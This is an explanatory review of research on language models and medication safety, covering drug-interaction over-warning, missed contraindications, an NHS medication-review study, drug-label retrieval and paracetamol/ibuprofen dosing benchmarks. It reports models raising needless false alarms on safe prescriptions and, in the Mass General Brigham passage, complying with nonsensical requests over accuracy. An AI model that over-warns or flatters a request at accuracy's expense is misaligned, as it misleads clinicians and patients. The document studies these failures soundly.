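Needless warnings also add to the alerts that clinicians already dismiss. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with UpToDate, a standard reference for clinicians, on intensive care patients' medicines. ChatGPT-5 flagged significantly more interactions, with lower specificity. Drug databases disagree about which interactions matter, so not every extra flag was a mistake.

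A needless warning is usually less harmful than a missed one when the drug has a good alternative, but it may be more dangerous when the treatment is urgent. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors, so a hospital would want to see separate rates of missed and needless warnings for the drugs it uses.

### Contraindications that models miss

Models also make the opposite error. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 2,443 conversations between doctors and patients, each with a hidden risk. The risk was a contraindication in 1,063 conversations and an interaction with another drug in 1,380. The model then chose among three medicines: one unrelated to the complaint, one that treated it but was unsafe for this patient, and one that was effective and safe.

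DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, scored highest of the eight models, with 59.3% on contraindications and 38.1% on interactions. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%. Guessing would give 33.3%, but the eight models averaged only 28.2% on interactions. A plausible explanation is that models choose the unsafe drug because it fits the symptoms so well.

The answer key may partly explain these results. A language model wrote the conversations, and GPT-4 selected which ones to keep. Zhao and colleagues treated a drug as safe if their database didn't list the relevant risk for it. Some of these "safe" options may be unsafe because the database can lack entries, particularly for interactions, where there are so many combinations to record. All eight models are also old now. RxSafeBench is decent evidence that models of that period often overlooked risks that a patient mentioned in passing, but its exact percentages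 deserve little weight.

*Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems*, by Li, Du and colleagues, tested eight chatbots on 20 February 2025. According to the abstract, 75% omitted critical contraindications, such as optic neuritis for ethambutol. Ethambutol is a tuberculosis drug that can damage the optic nerve, and optic neuritis is an inflammation of that nerve.

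The 75% is the share of eight chatbots that missed a contraindication in one difficult prescription, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots miss contraindications in general. The prescription combined ethambutol with three other drugs for a 61-year-old man who had optic neuritis and tuberculosis affecting the brain. Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the danger to his sight, but the other six chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not. On an easier prescription, five of the eight noticed that a 16-year-old boy shouldn't have the antibiotic levofloxacin.

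The failure was still serious, because the prescription named both the drug and the eye disease. But the failure doesn't show whether the six chatbots lacked the fact about ethambutol or had it and didn't use it. Either is possible, especially since general text covers contraindications less often than drugs' uses, as *LABEL* (2026) found for Wikipedia.

*Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) tests whether a model abandons a suitable treatment when a new detail about the patient rules it out. Its benchmark, ClinPivot, starts with a disease and a drug that treats it. It then adds a detail, such as an allergy, a second illness or another medicine, and asks the model to choose from up to six drugs. In some cases the detail only makes another drug look plausible and the original is still the right choice, so a model can't succeed by always switching.

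Six models, including o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 93% and 96% on MedQA but only between 62% and 69% on ClinPivot. DeepSeek R1 had the second-highest MedQA score and the second-lowest ClinPivot score. The models' ranking is more informative than the size of the gap between the two tests, because ClinPivot takes its answers from a database of links between drugs and diseases that doesn't rank them by guidelines. An option marked wrong can be another drug that the database lists for the same disease, and choosing it may be reasonable.

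### Training models on changed patients

If models over-warn and under-warn because they have learned mostly from fixed examples, practice on cases where the patient's details change should help. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned clinical guidelines into small computer programs that take a patient's details and return the recommended action. They could then produce many practice cases with known answers by changing one detail and rerunning the program.

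They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on this material and tested it on guidelines it hadn't seen in training. The share of pairs with both answers correct rose from 35% to 51% when the edit changed the right action, and from 47% to 59% when the edit should have made no difference. A version trained on more ordinary questions and answers reached 41% and 52%. Training can therefore partly correct the weakness, at least in a small model, although the trained model still failed on about half the pairs that required a change.

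Khosravi and colleagues reduced false alarms in a similar way. Before training, Qwen3-8B flagged 47.7% of the safe prescriptions in MedGuardBench. Training it on patient profiles, with explanations that tied each risk to a particular detail, cut this to 16.0%. The researchers then trained it to check the patient's details against each type of risk in writing before giving a verdict, and false alarms fell to 9.7%. The model also caught slightly more of the unsafe prescriptions than before, 97.4% instead of 95.8%, so it hadn't simply become more permissive.

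Supplying a finished check in the prompt didn't have the same effect, which suggests that the model benefited from working through the details itself. None of the test drugs had appeared in training, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. But the trained models still raised too many false alarms on data from real patients, partly because training on simpler, invented profiles had made them more likely to treat any extra detail as a risk.

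Cho and colleagues compared two ways of teaching overlapping facts about drugs and diseases. Qwen3-8B scored 62.5% on ClinPivot before training. After training on the facts as questions and answers, it scored 61.1%, even though its MedQA score rose. After training on the facts as treatment decisions for particular patients, it scored 70.9%.

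## Whether errors come from missing facts or from misapplied ones

Six of the eight chatbots that Li and colleagues tested did not warn that ethambutol could harm a man whose optic nerve was already inflamed. If they lacked that fact, a drug label containing it might have fixed the error. If they had the fact but failed to connect it with the man's eye disease, a drug database would have helped little. They would have needed, for example, training on cases in which the patient's details change, or a separate program that compares each prescription with the patient's illnesses.

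The missing fact can also be about the patient. The reason a doctor started this woman on verapamil last month isn't on any drug label, so the model has to find it in her record or ask someone.

A study of NHS patients attributes most errors to misapplied knowledge, while a study of drug texts attributes most to missing facts.

### Separating knowledge from its use

One way to tell missing facts from misapplied ones is to ask a model for a fact and then give it a task that depends on that fact. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes such an experiment on five older models, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Llama models from Meta. Researchers first confirmed that the models could always match brand-name drugs with their generic names. They then sent each model 50 requests that made no sense because both names referred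 to the same drug. One request was for a note telling people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol, which is acetaminophen, had new side effects. The models overwhelmingly complied.

Missing knowledge can't explain that result, but a tendency to comply with requests can. The task was to write a note, not to check whether it made sense, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about clinical decisions.

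Another way to tell missing facts from misapplied ones is to give the model the fact and see whether the error disappears. Researchers have tried this with dosing rules and with drug labels. If the error persists, the model has misapplied the fact. If the error disappears, the cause is less certain, because the added text also draws the model's attention to a fact it may already have known. Repeating the patients' allergy lists drew attention in this way for the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

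### The records of 277 NHS patients

The most detailed evidence for misapplied knowledge comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had access to the records of about 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to review patients' medicines, list any problems that mattered and propose what to do. The model worked from memory, without the British National Formulary (the standard UK reference on medicines) or national guidelines.

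The team chose 300 patients. A third had met at least one prescribing safety indicator, a fixed rule that searches records for known hazards, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller in a patient with a peptic ulcer. Another third met no indicator but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of medicines and recent contact with their practice. The rest came from the wider group of patients who met no indicator, and the model had flagged half of them. The team excluded 23 patients because of data problems, leaving 277. These patients were more complicated than those on an ordinary practice list, so the error rates don't apply directly to everyday use.

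One clinician with expertise in medication safety judged every review, with the patient's record and the model's answer on screen. The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients, and the model had flagged all 206. It identified every problem correctly in 121 patients. In 57 of the other 85, it mixed real problems with mistaken ones, and in 28 it listed only real problems but missed others. Among the 121, the proposed action was right for 71, partly right for 46 and wrong for 4.

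Of the 277 patients, 71 needed no action, and the model agreed about 59 of them. Counting these, it got the whole review right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), but for only 71 of the 206 who had a problem (about 34%).

### The 178 failures

Normand and colleagues found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

In 51 cases the model was overconfident, making a firm recommendation when something important was uncertain. One 32-year-old woman was taking the combined contraceptive pill, and her record showed a pregnancy five months earlier. The model recommended stopping the pill immediately, without checking whether she was still pregnant. In another patient, it identified an interaction between the painkiller naproxen and methotrexate, which a specialist prescribes for rheumatic disease. It recommended withholding the methotrexate, which could have brought the disease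 back, and did not suggest speaking to the specialist.

Another 49 failures came from following a guideline that didn't suit the patient. In one case, an 80-year-old woman with coronary heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model treated their absence as a gap in her care and recommended restarting all four. The reviewer thought that stopping them had been appropriate for someone near the end of her life.

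In 30 cases, the model made mistakes about how British healthcare works. A 56-year-old woman was taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model flagged this as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller one. Her doctor intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. Another woman, who had type 1 diabetes, had no insulin on her medication list, so the model recommended starting it urgently. She must already have been getting insulin, since people with type 1 diabetes can't live without it. The hospital supplied it, and the practice's record didn't show it.

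Only 25 failures were errors of fact. In three different patients, the model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, first as a product containing the anticlotting drug clopidogrel, then as a calcium channel blocker, and then as an opioid. For a 49-year-old man on 30 mg of the antidepressant citalopram, the model gave the maximum for his age as 20 mg instead of 40 mg.

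In the remaining 23 cases, the model identified the right goal but proposed an unsafe way to reach it. A 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment and constipation was taking amitriptyline, which can worsen both. The model was right to recommend stopping it, but advised doing so at once, when the dose should be reduced over several weeks. For a 27-year-old woman with severe obesity, it recommended stopping her contraceptive pill before discussing alternatives, which would have left her without contraception in between.

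By this count, poor use of context caused 153 of the 178 failures (86%), about six for every error of fact. Many of the MedPIC-Bench errors that Hou and colleagues describe also involved poor use of context.

### How firm the six-to-one ratio is

The ratio depends on a judgement about why each answer went wrong, and nobody asked the model for the relevant facts separately. A bad recommendation about stopping amitriptyline could mean that the model lacked the fact that patients should come off it gradually, or that it had the fact and failed to apply it. Normand and colleagues argue that the model had enough knowledge to identify relevant safety concerns in every patient who had any. But the model could identify a drug as a problem without having the facts about how to stop it.

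Some of the cases could belong to a different group. A 68-year-old man was taking 5 mg of apixaban twice a day and had a creatinine of 135 µmol/L, or about 1.5 mg/dL. The model recommended a lower dose because of his kidneys. As in the earlier case of the 82-year-old woman, the dose reduction for atrial fibrillation requires two of three criteria, and he apparently met only the one for creatinine. Normand and colleagues count this as applying a guideline too rigidly, but if the model treated one criterion as enough, it had the rule wrong. The same group includes a warning about muscle damage from low-dose atorvastatin taken with amlodipine, an interaction that matters for a different statin.

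Conversely, some of the errors classed as factual are lapses of logic. In one case, the model stopped a patient's ibuprofen and at the same time started a drug to protect the stomach from it, even though stopping the ibuprofen removed the reason for the second drug.

The 30 misreadings of British practice are the largest group in dispute. Normand and colleagues say these failures "point to a gap in base knowledge", but count them as contextual. Reclassifying all 30 gives 55 failures from missing facts and 123 from misapplied ones. Misapplication is still more common, but the ratio falls from six to one to a little over two to one.

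The model's instructions help to settle some of these cases. They included the fact that duplicate prescriptions are often a deliberate way to reach a dose, so the model already had this general fact when it objected to the two ramipril tablets. It may still have lacked the narrower fact that no 3.75 mg tablet exists. For another patient, it recommended a 6 mg perindopril tablet, which doesn't exist either. The model was also instructed to consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care and not to infer a need for treatment from frailty codes alone, so ignorance of the principle is a poor explanation for restarting four drugs in a frail 80-year-old woman. Guideline failures of this sort are probably the study's best evidence of misapplied knowledge.

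However, the instructions may partly explain the overconfident answers. The team required specific actions to discourage the model from answering every question with advice to see a doctor. A referral to a specialist didn't count on its own, and neither did closer monitoring when a medicine was the problem. The reviewer then faulted the model for failing to consult specialists.

Gathering information should have come first in 42 of the overconfident recommendations and 12 of the unsafe sequences. Together these make up 30% of all failures. The missing fact was usually about the patient, and the model had little chance of finding it because it answered in a single pass and couldn't ask a question or look anything up. The records had coded entries but not the doctors' free-text notes, which might have explained why someone started or stopped a drug. A pharmacist with the same record could have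 phoned the practice. Even so, the model could have recommended a pregnancy test before any change to the pill.

### Harm, repeated runs and complicated patients

A clinician also graded how much harm would have resulted if someone had followed the model's advice without checking it. The advice would have caused no harm in 48.3% of the graded failures, mild harm in 43.5%, and moderate harm, meaning further treatment or lasting damage, in 7.5%. One failure could have caused severe harm, and none was likely to cause or hasten death. These percentages fit a total of 147 cases, not 178, so there may be one grade per patient. If so, about 12 of the 277 patients faced moderate or severe harm. As Normand and colleagues point out, medication reviews mostly concern long-term treatment, where a mistake may do less damage than in an emergency.

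The potentially severe case involved a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and heart failure who had recently started verapamil. The model correctly identified her heart failure as a contraindication to the drug, but still gave dangerous advice. It said to stop verapamil immediately, without finding out why she was taking it, probably to control her heart rate, or arranging a safer alternative. The instructions may also have contributed, because their example of a correct answer began "Stop verapamil immediately", although the reason in that example was an interaction with another heart drug.

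The model's answers also changed when the team ran it ten times on each patient. The best and worst runs for the same patient differed by an average of 0.55 on a 0-to-1 scale that combined finding the problems with proposing the right action. Only 14% of patients received highly consistent reviews. If the model flagged a patient at first, it had a 96.4% chance of flagging them on another run, but if it cleared a patient at first, it had only a 62.9% chance of clearing them again.

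At those rates, a fresh run would flag about 199 of the 206 patients with a problem and clear about 45 of the 71 without one. It would agree with the clinician on 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the original run. Normand and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards an answer one has already seen. The perfect detection rate is therefore partly due to the study's design.

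The variation between runs is weak evidence that the errors come from misapplied facts, because a model that handles a patient correctly on some runs probably has the facts it needs. But a model that lacks a fact can also guess differently each time, as gpt-oss-120b did with Monomil XL.

Performance fell as patients' cases became more complicated. The clinician's scores for the reviews averaged 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Reviews were also worse for older patients and those with more illnesses, but age, illnesses and medicines overlapped too much for the team to separate their effects, and together they explained only 10% of the variation in scores. Reviewing a longer medication list means knowing more facts and combining more of them, so the decline could come from missing facts or from misapplied ones.

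The model did much better on single, well-known rules. In 52 patients, the clinician agreed that a prescribing safety indicator had found a real problem. The model identified that problem in 43 of them and proposed the right action in 40. This is an easier test than getting a whole review right, but the results suggest that explicit rules such as "no anti-inflammatories with a peptic ulcer" weren't the main difficulty. Applying the indicators also required judgement, since the clinician thought that roughly 30% of their alerts didn't justify the action they implied.

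In an automated comparison, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.46 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.33. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.20, and MedGemma 27B, the version with medical training, scored 0.24. Medical training therefore helped less than using a more capable general model, which is hard to explain if the main problem was a shortage of medical facts. However, the scoring key came from the clinician's comments on gpt-oss-120b's own answers, which may have favoured that model. The secure computing environment also couldn't run the largest models available in late 2025, so these results don't show how the best models of the time would have done.

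### Contraindications that general text leaves out

*LABEL*, from November 2026, supports the opposite diagnosis. The researchers suspected that models learn less about contraindications because their training text mentions contraindications less. For each of 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a large database of links between drugs and diseases, they drew three indications (diseases the drug is approved to treat) and three contraindications. They then searched Wikipedia, PubMed abstracts and US drug labels for each disease's name.

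| Text | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Matching section of the drug label | 19.1% | 2.6% |
| Whole drug label | 23.7% | 22.9% |

The label figures cover the 472 drugs for which the researchers found a label. The matching section is "Indications and Usage" for indications and "Contraindications" for contraindications.

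Famous drugs have longer articles, so the team compared each drug's indications with its own contraindications. For drug *d*, let *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ be the numbers of its indications that a text mentions and omits, *C*⁺ and *C*⁻ the same for contraindications, and *N* the total. The combined odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_d I_d^{+}\, C_d^{-} / N_d}{\sum_d I_d^{-}\, C_d^{+} / N_d}$$

Suppose an article mentions two of a drug's three indications and one of its three contraindications. The drug adds (2 × 2)/6 to the ratio's numerator and (1 × 1)/6 to its denominator, so the ratio for that drug alone would be 4. A ratio of 1 means a text covers indications and contraindications equally. Across all the drugs, the ratio was 2.43 for Wikipedia, 2.77 for PubMed and 1.05 for whole labels.

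The low percentages for labels partly reflect PrimeKG's very specific disease names. For example, PrimeKG lists adult-onset myasthenia gravis as a contraindication for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The label's most prominent warning mentions myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, but the search didn't count it because it lacks the term "adult-onset", even though the warning would have been enough for a prescriber reading the label.

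PrimeKG also uses "contraindication" loosely. When four people read a sample of the matching sentences, they classed only 10% to 11% as formal prohibitions and over 80% as warnings or calls for caution. This explains why so few of these sentences are in the label's "Contraindications" section. Software that searches only that section will miss most of them, because they are in other parts of the label, such as the boxed warning at the top and the section on precautions.

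### What small models know about contraindications

The team then tested five versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Each question gave a drug and five diseases, and the model had to pick either the disease that the drug treats (an indication) or the one that makes it unsafe (a contraindication). From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 49.8% on indications, but only from 22.2% to 27.2% on contraindications. Guessing would give 20%.

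These results come from small models, so they can't show that frontier models know equally little about contraindications. The link with training text is only a correlation, and the researchers used Wikipedia and PubMed as stand-ins for that text because Qwen2.5's developers don't publish its exact training data.

The largest Qwen model did better on facts that Wikipedia mentions, as the explanation predicts. It got 40.0% of the mentioned contraindications right and 26.2% of the others. But it got 84.2% of the mentioned indications right, more than twice its score for mentioned contraindications, so whether a text contains a fact can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that position and repetition matter, since an article usually opens with what a drug is for and may mention a risk once in a long list. Only 40 of the 600 contraindications tested appeared in Wikipedia, so the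 40.0% is a rough figure.

### Looking the fact up in the label

If a model lacks a safety fact, the obvious response is to look for the answer in the drug's label. *LABEL* tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Granite-3.1-8B. Each model was given the question twice, once with a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed and once with a passage of the same length from the drug's label. The wrong options were now mostly diseases closely related to the correct one, and the models could also answer that they lacked enough information.

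The label contained the relevant condition for 135 contraindication questions. On these, accuracy rose from 40.0% with the general passage to 55.8% with the label passage. Labels contain some warnings that are hard to find elsewhere. For example, the label for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine linked it with angle-closure glaucoma, an eye emergency, but neither Wikipedia nor the PubMed abstracts did.

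The benefit nearly vanishes over the full set of questions. The label passage lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on the 211 contraindication questions where the label didn't mention the exact condition. A system that used labels for safety questions and general text for the rest gained 1.5 points over all 726 questions, which is small enough to be chance.

The test was also easier than real use in one respect. The researchers knew the correct answer and took each passage from the text around any mention of it, while software answering a real question has to find the passage without knowing the answer. Even with this help, the models failed to pick the right condition in 44% of the questions where the label contained it, mostly because they declined to answer.

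Xiong and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, studied the search problem on larger models. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, wrote more than 17,000 questions about 700 drug labels with the help of language models and FDA reviewers. A typical question asks how food affects the absorption of a drug. The models answered from memory, then with the whole label, and then with only the passage that contained the answer. These are the results for questions that a single section can answer:

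| Model | From memory | With the whole label | With the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 54.1% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 54.6% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus | 36.9% | 56.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama 8B | 0.2% | 50.0% | 77.7% |

The first column extends *LABEL*'s finding to models much stronger than the Qwen2.5 family. GPT-5.2 could answer fewer than a third of these questions from memory. Many of the questions concern obscure details, so GPT-5.2 may still know the well-known contraindications of common drugs, but its memory is not reliable enough for the details of a label.

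When given the right passage, the weakest model scored within four points of the strongest. The difficulty was in finding that passage, since giving a model the whole label helped far less than giving it the relevant part. On questions that required two sections, GPT-5.2 scored 45.2% from memory, 41.7% with the whole label, and 80.6% with the right passages. The best search method that Xiong and colleagues tried ranked the needed passage first for only 58% of the single-section questions. Some of the errors that remained with the right passage may be faults in the test, because language models helped to write the questions and graded the answers.

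A retrieved warning can also belong to a different drug. *LABEL* records a search for tretinoin, a skin treatment, that returned the label of a gel combining it with the antibiotic clindamycin. The label warns about inflammatory bowel disease because of the clindamycin. A system that attributed the warning to tretinoin alone would be wrong, even though it could cite a real label.

A system that uses labels for safety questions should therefore search the whole document, check which ingredient a warning concerns and tell the user when the label doesn't mention the patient's condition, because that omission doesn't show that the drug is safe for that patient. *LABEL* proposes much the same design, but has so far tested only the step that chooses between the label and general text.

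### Why the two studies disagree

*LABEL* concludes that models fail on medication safety because general text lacks safety facts, not because models can't reason about risk. Normand and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is how models apply what they know, and that better retrieval won't fix most of the failures they saw. Each study's evidence is reasonable for the task it set, but neither study supports such a general conclusion.

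The largest model in *LABEL* has 14 billion parameters, while the model that reviewed the NHS patients has roughly 120 billion. Smaller models probably lack more facts, and other research fits this. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), eleven doctors helped to review 75 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and limited medical knowledge was the main bottleneck.

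The tasks also made different errors visible. *LABEL* asked about drugs and diseases with no patient involved, so a model had no opportunity to misapply a fact. The NHS study used real patients, but missing facts were harder to detect there. A model that lacks a contraindication usually leaves it out, and the reviewer has to notice the omission in an otherwise plausible answer. A wrong claim, like the one about Monomil XL, appears in the answer, where the reviewer can check it. The 25 errors of fact therefore probably undercount the facts the model lacked.

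The studies count different things as facts. In *LABEL*, a fact is a link between a drug and a named disease. In a medication review, the model also needs to know which tablet strengths exist, who supplies insulin and how quickly a patient can come off amitriptyline. The ratio between the two kinds of error can change from 6:1 to 2:1 depending on whether someone classes mistakes about these details as missing knowledge or poor judgement.

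*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' errors to both missing and misapplied facts. It tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, where verified physicians had answered. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%. The paper attributes 35% to 48% of failures to an inability to fit medical knowledge to the patient, and calls this the dominant problem. But it also reports that giving models retrieved information recovers much of the lost performance, and concludes from this that the failures stem from gaps in knowledge.

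Both findings can be true. A retrieved guideline may supply a fact the model lacked, or it may lead the model to use information it already had but had not applied, as the repeated allergy lists did. Improvement after retrieval is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

A model can know a drug's uses or side effects without knowing its contraindications, as the gap between 84.2% and 40.0% in the largest Qwen model shows. It can also know a contraindication and still fail to act on it safely, as in the case of the woman on verapamil. Larger models have probably closed much of the gap in knowledge for common drugs, but the label questions suggest that it remains for finer details. Giving a model the label is therefore sensible even if most of its errors have another cause.

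A hospital could find out how to fix its own model's errors by taking a sample of wrong answers and testing the model on each rule separately. If the model's answer is that a patient can stop amitriptyline overnight, access to a drug reference should help. If the answer correctly describes a gradual reduction, the hospital would do better to require a written schedule for every drug that patients shouldn't stop suddenly, and to block any plan without one. If the answer is correct but the model wasn't given enough information to determine how long the woman had been taking the drug, it would need her full record or a way to request that information.

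## Whether models get the dose right

A model that correctly advises reducing amitriptyline gradually still has to put numbers in the schedule. A contraindication usually leads to a yes or a no, but a dose can be wrong by a tenth or by a factor of ten, and it has to satisfy several conditions at once.

Units can cause dosing errors, because a skin patch may release a drug in micrograms per hour while the tablet that replaces it comes in milligrams. Many drugs have a maximum single dose, a minimum interval between doses and a maximum total for any 24 hours. Checking that total means adding up all of the drug the patient has taken, including any in a cold remedy. Patients with weak kidneys or a damaged liver may need a lower dose. Switching a patient to a related drug means converting the old dose using an approximate ratio.

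### Another dose of a painkiller

The simplest dosing questions are about over-the-counter painkillers, and Kousar and colleagues built a test called DoseBench from 230 such questions. They took 145 from Reddit posts, adapted 77 from existing medical datasets and wrote the other eight. The right answer is yes for 74 questions, no for 114 and "ambiguous" for 42, usually because the question leaves out something essential, such as the time of the last dose. Two people labelled all the questions independently and agreed on 222.

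The answers follow the US labels of three products. The labeled dose of Extra Strength Tylenol (paracetamol) is 1,000 mg every six hours, up to 3,000 mg in 24 hours. The limit for Advil (ibuprofen) is 400 mg at a time and 1,200 mg in 24 hours.

Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted.

| Model | Accuracy | False approvals | Ambiguous questions recognised |
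|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

A false approval is a yes to a dose that the rules prohibit, so the third column covers only the 114 questions whose correct answer is no. Answering no to every question would get 49.6% of them right, and most of the models did only a little better.

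These are not the best models of 2026. The first five are small open models from 2024, and GPT-4o-mini is about as old. Kousar and colleagues ran the two newer OpenAI models with extended reasoning switched off, and asked every model for an explanation of only one or two sentences. Working through the steps should help with questions that require adding up several doses. The results are therefore weak evidence about a leading model that takes time to reason, but they are relevant to cheap, fast models.

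Accuracy scores also don't show what kind of errors the models made. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. Of the 114 prohibited doses, it rejected 56 and approved 55, which is little better than chance. GPT-5.6-terra approved only 17 but rejected just 55. It presumably answered "ambiguous" for most of the other 42, which is much safer than "yes" but doesn't tell the reader that the dose is too high.

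Repeating the question did not protect against wrong answers. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent of the eight models, giving its most common answer in 93.6% of runs on average, but that answer was wrong for almost half of the questions.

### 2,000 mg, twice a day

GPT-4o-mini approved a Reddit user's plan to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. The plan needs three separate checks.

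| Check | The plan | The limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose | 2,000 mg | 1,000 mg | Twice the limit |
| Interval | 12 hours, if evenly spaced | 6 hours | Within the limit |
| Total in 24 hours | 4,000 mg | 4,000 mg in general, 3,000 mg on the Extra Strength label | Within the general limit only |

GPT-4o-mini's answer addressed only the daily total. When another user asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, the same model answered no and cited the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. The first error is therefore an unusually clear case of a model failing to apply a fact it had. The model may have focused on the daily total because the user had already calculated it as 4,000 mg.

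The table also shows how the choice of limit affects the scoring. Taking 1,000 mg every six hours adds up to 4,000 mg a day, which meets the general limit but exceeds the Extra Strength label's 3,000 mg. DoseBench uses the label's limit when the product is known, so it would count a model's approval based on the general limit as a false approval. Another question is about taking three Advil tablets, or 600 mg, at once. The label's limit is 400 mg, although doctors do prescribe 600 mg of ibuprofen.

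Kousar and colleagues state that their answer key shows whether a dose follows the rules, not whether it is safe for every patient. Some of the doses that models wrongly approved therefore depart from a cautious label but would harm few people. This makes the 60.5% figure less alarming, by an unknown amount. Label caution does less to explain why one model approved four times as many prohibited doses as another, because both were given the same questions and graded with the same key.

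### Supplying the facts, or a checklist

If models failed because they lacked the label's limits, supplying the limits should fix most of the errors. Kousar and colleagues tried this with a sheet of dosing facts and warnings. They also tried a checklist that contained no facts about the drugs but told the model to check the strength, the proposed dose, earlier doses, the time elapsed, the 24-hour total and anything missing. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini, the most accurate model without help:

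| Prompt | Accuracy | False approvals | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| With the checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| With the dosing facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| With both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |

Giving the models the dosing facts raised accuracy in all eight, by a median of 3.7 points, but six became worse at recognising ambiguous questions, possibly because a model is more likely to apply a rule it has just been given. For example, a model that has just read "1,000 mg every six hours" may approve another 500 mg even though the question omits the time of the last dose. GPT-5.6-terra scored highest with the facts, at 67.0%, so about a third of its answers were still wrong, and missing drug facts can't be the main cause of those errors.

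Giving a model a retrieved drug label may improve its answers on average but also make it more likely to answer when it should ask a question first.

With the checklist, all eight models made fewer false approvals and recognised more of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4-mini's false approvals fell to zero, but it got only 71 of the 230 questions right (30.9%). Of those 71, 40 were ambiguous questions, and the other 31 came from the 188 questions that had a definite answer. Answering yes to every question would have scored slightly higher overall, at 32.2%, but would have been far more dangerous.

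Giving models both the facts and the checklist was a reasonable compromise for most of them. Seven of the eight were more accurate than with the question alone, and seven made fewer false approvals. GPT-4o-mini still approved 41.2% of the prohibited doses.

### Doses for weaker kidneys

The patients in DoseBench questions are otherwise healthy adults unless the question specifies otherwise. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), a study by pharmacists in Leipzig, used the medication lists of 100 real patients from a geriatric hospital, who went home with an average of 11.4 drugs each. In October 2024 the researchers asked four chatbots whether any doses needed adjusting for the patient's kidney function: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Scite, a tool for searching research papers. They gave each chatbot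 every case in English and in German, and repeated both eight days later, for a total of 1,600 answers.

A pharmacist scored each of the 1,600 answers on a new scale with a maximum of 21 points, and the researchers converted the scores to percentages. An answer could earn up to four points each for its completeness, the presence of references, the suitability of those references, the correctness of its dose advice and the precision of that advice. It could earn one more for a reminder to consult a professional or monitor the patient. Answers lost points for faults such as irrelevant information, so scores could be negative, and they ranged from −19.0% to 95.2%.

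ChatGPT did best, with a median score of 76.2% in English. The score counts references as well as dose advice, so it isn't the percentage of doses that were right. A complete answer with perfect dose advice and no references would score 13 out of 21, or 62%, the same as a complete answer with excellent references and worthless dose advice. On the two items about the dose itself, ChatGPT averaged more than 70% of the available points in English.

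Scores fell as kidney function worsened for ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.36, so kidney function accounts for only about 5% to 13% of the variation in scores. Worse kidney function was more strongly correlated with potential harm, at 0.40 to 0.48 for the same three chatbots, although the average harm the pharmacist expected was mild at worst. Scores also tended to fall as the number of medicines rose, but the decline in the overall score was statistically significant only for Scite.

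Scores fell as kidney function declined, but one would expect that even from a chatbot that ignored kidney function, because "no change needed" is often correct for patients with normal or slightly reduced function. Most patients in the study were in that group. The advice matters most for patients with much weaker kidneys, and the study had only eight with severely reduced function and none with kidney failure. In English, Copilot and Gemini scored slightly higher for those eight than for patients with moderately reduced function, probably by chance.

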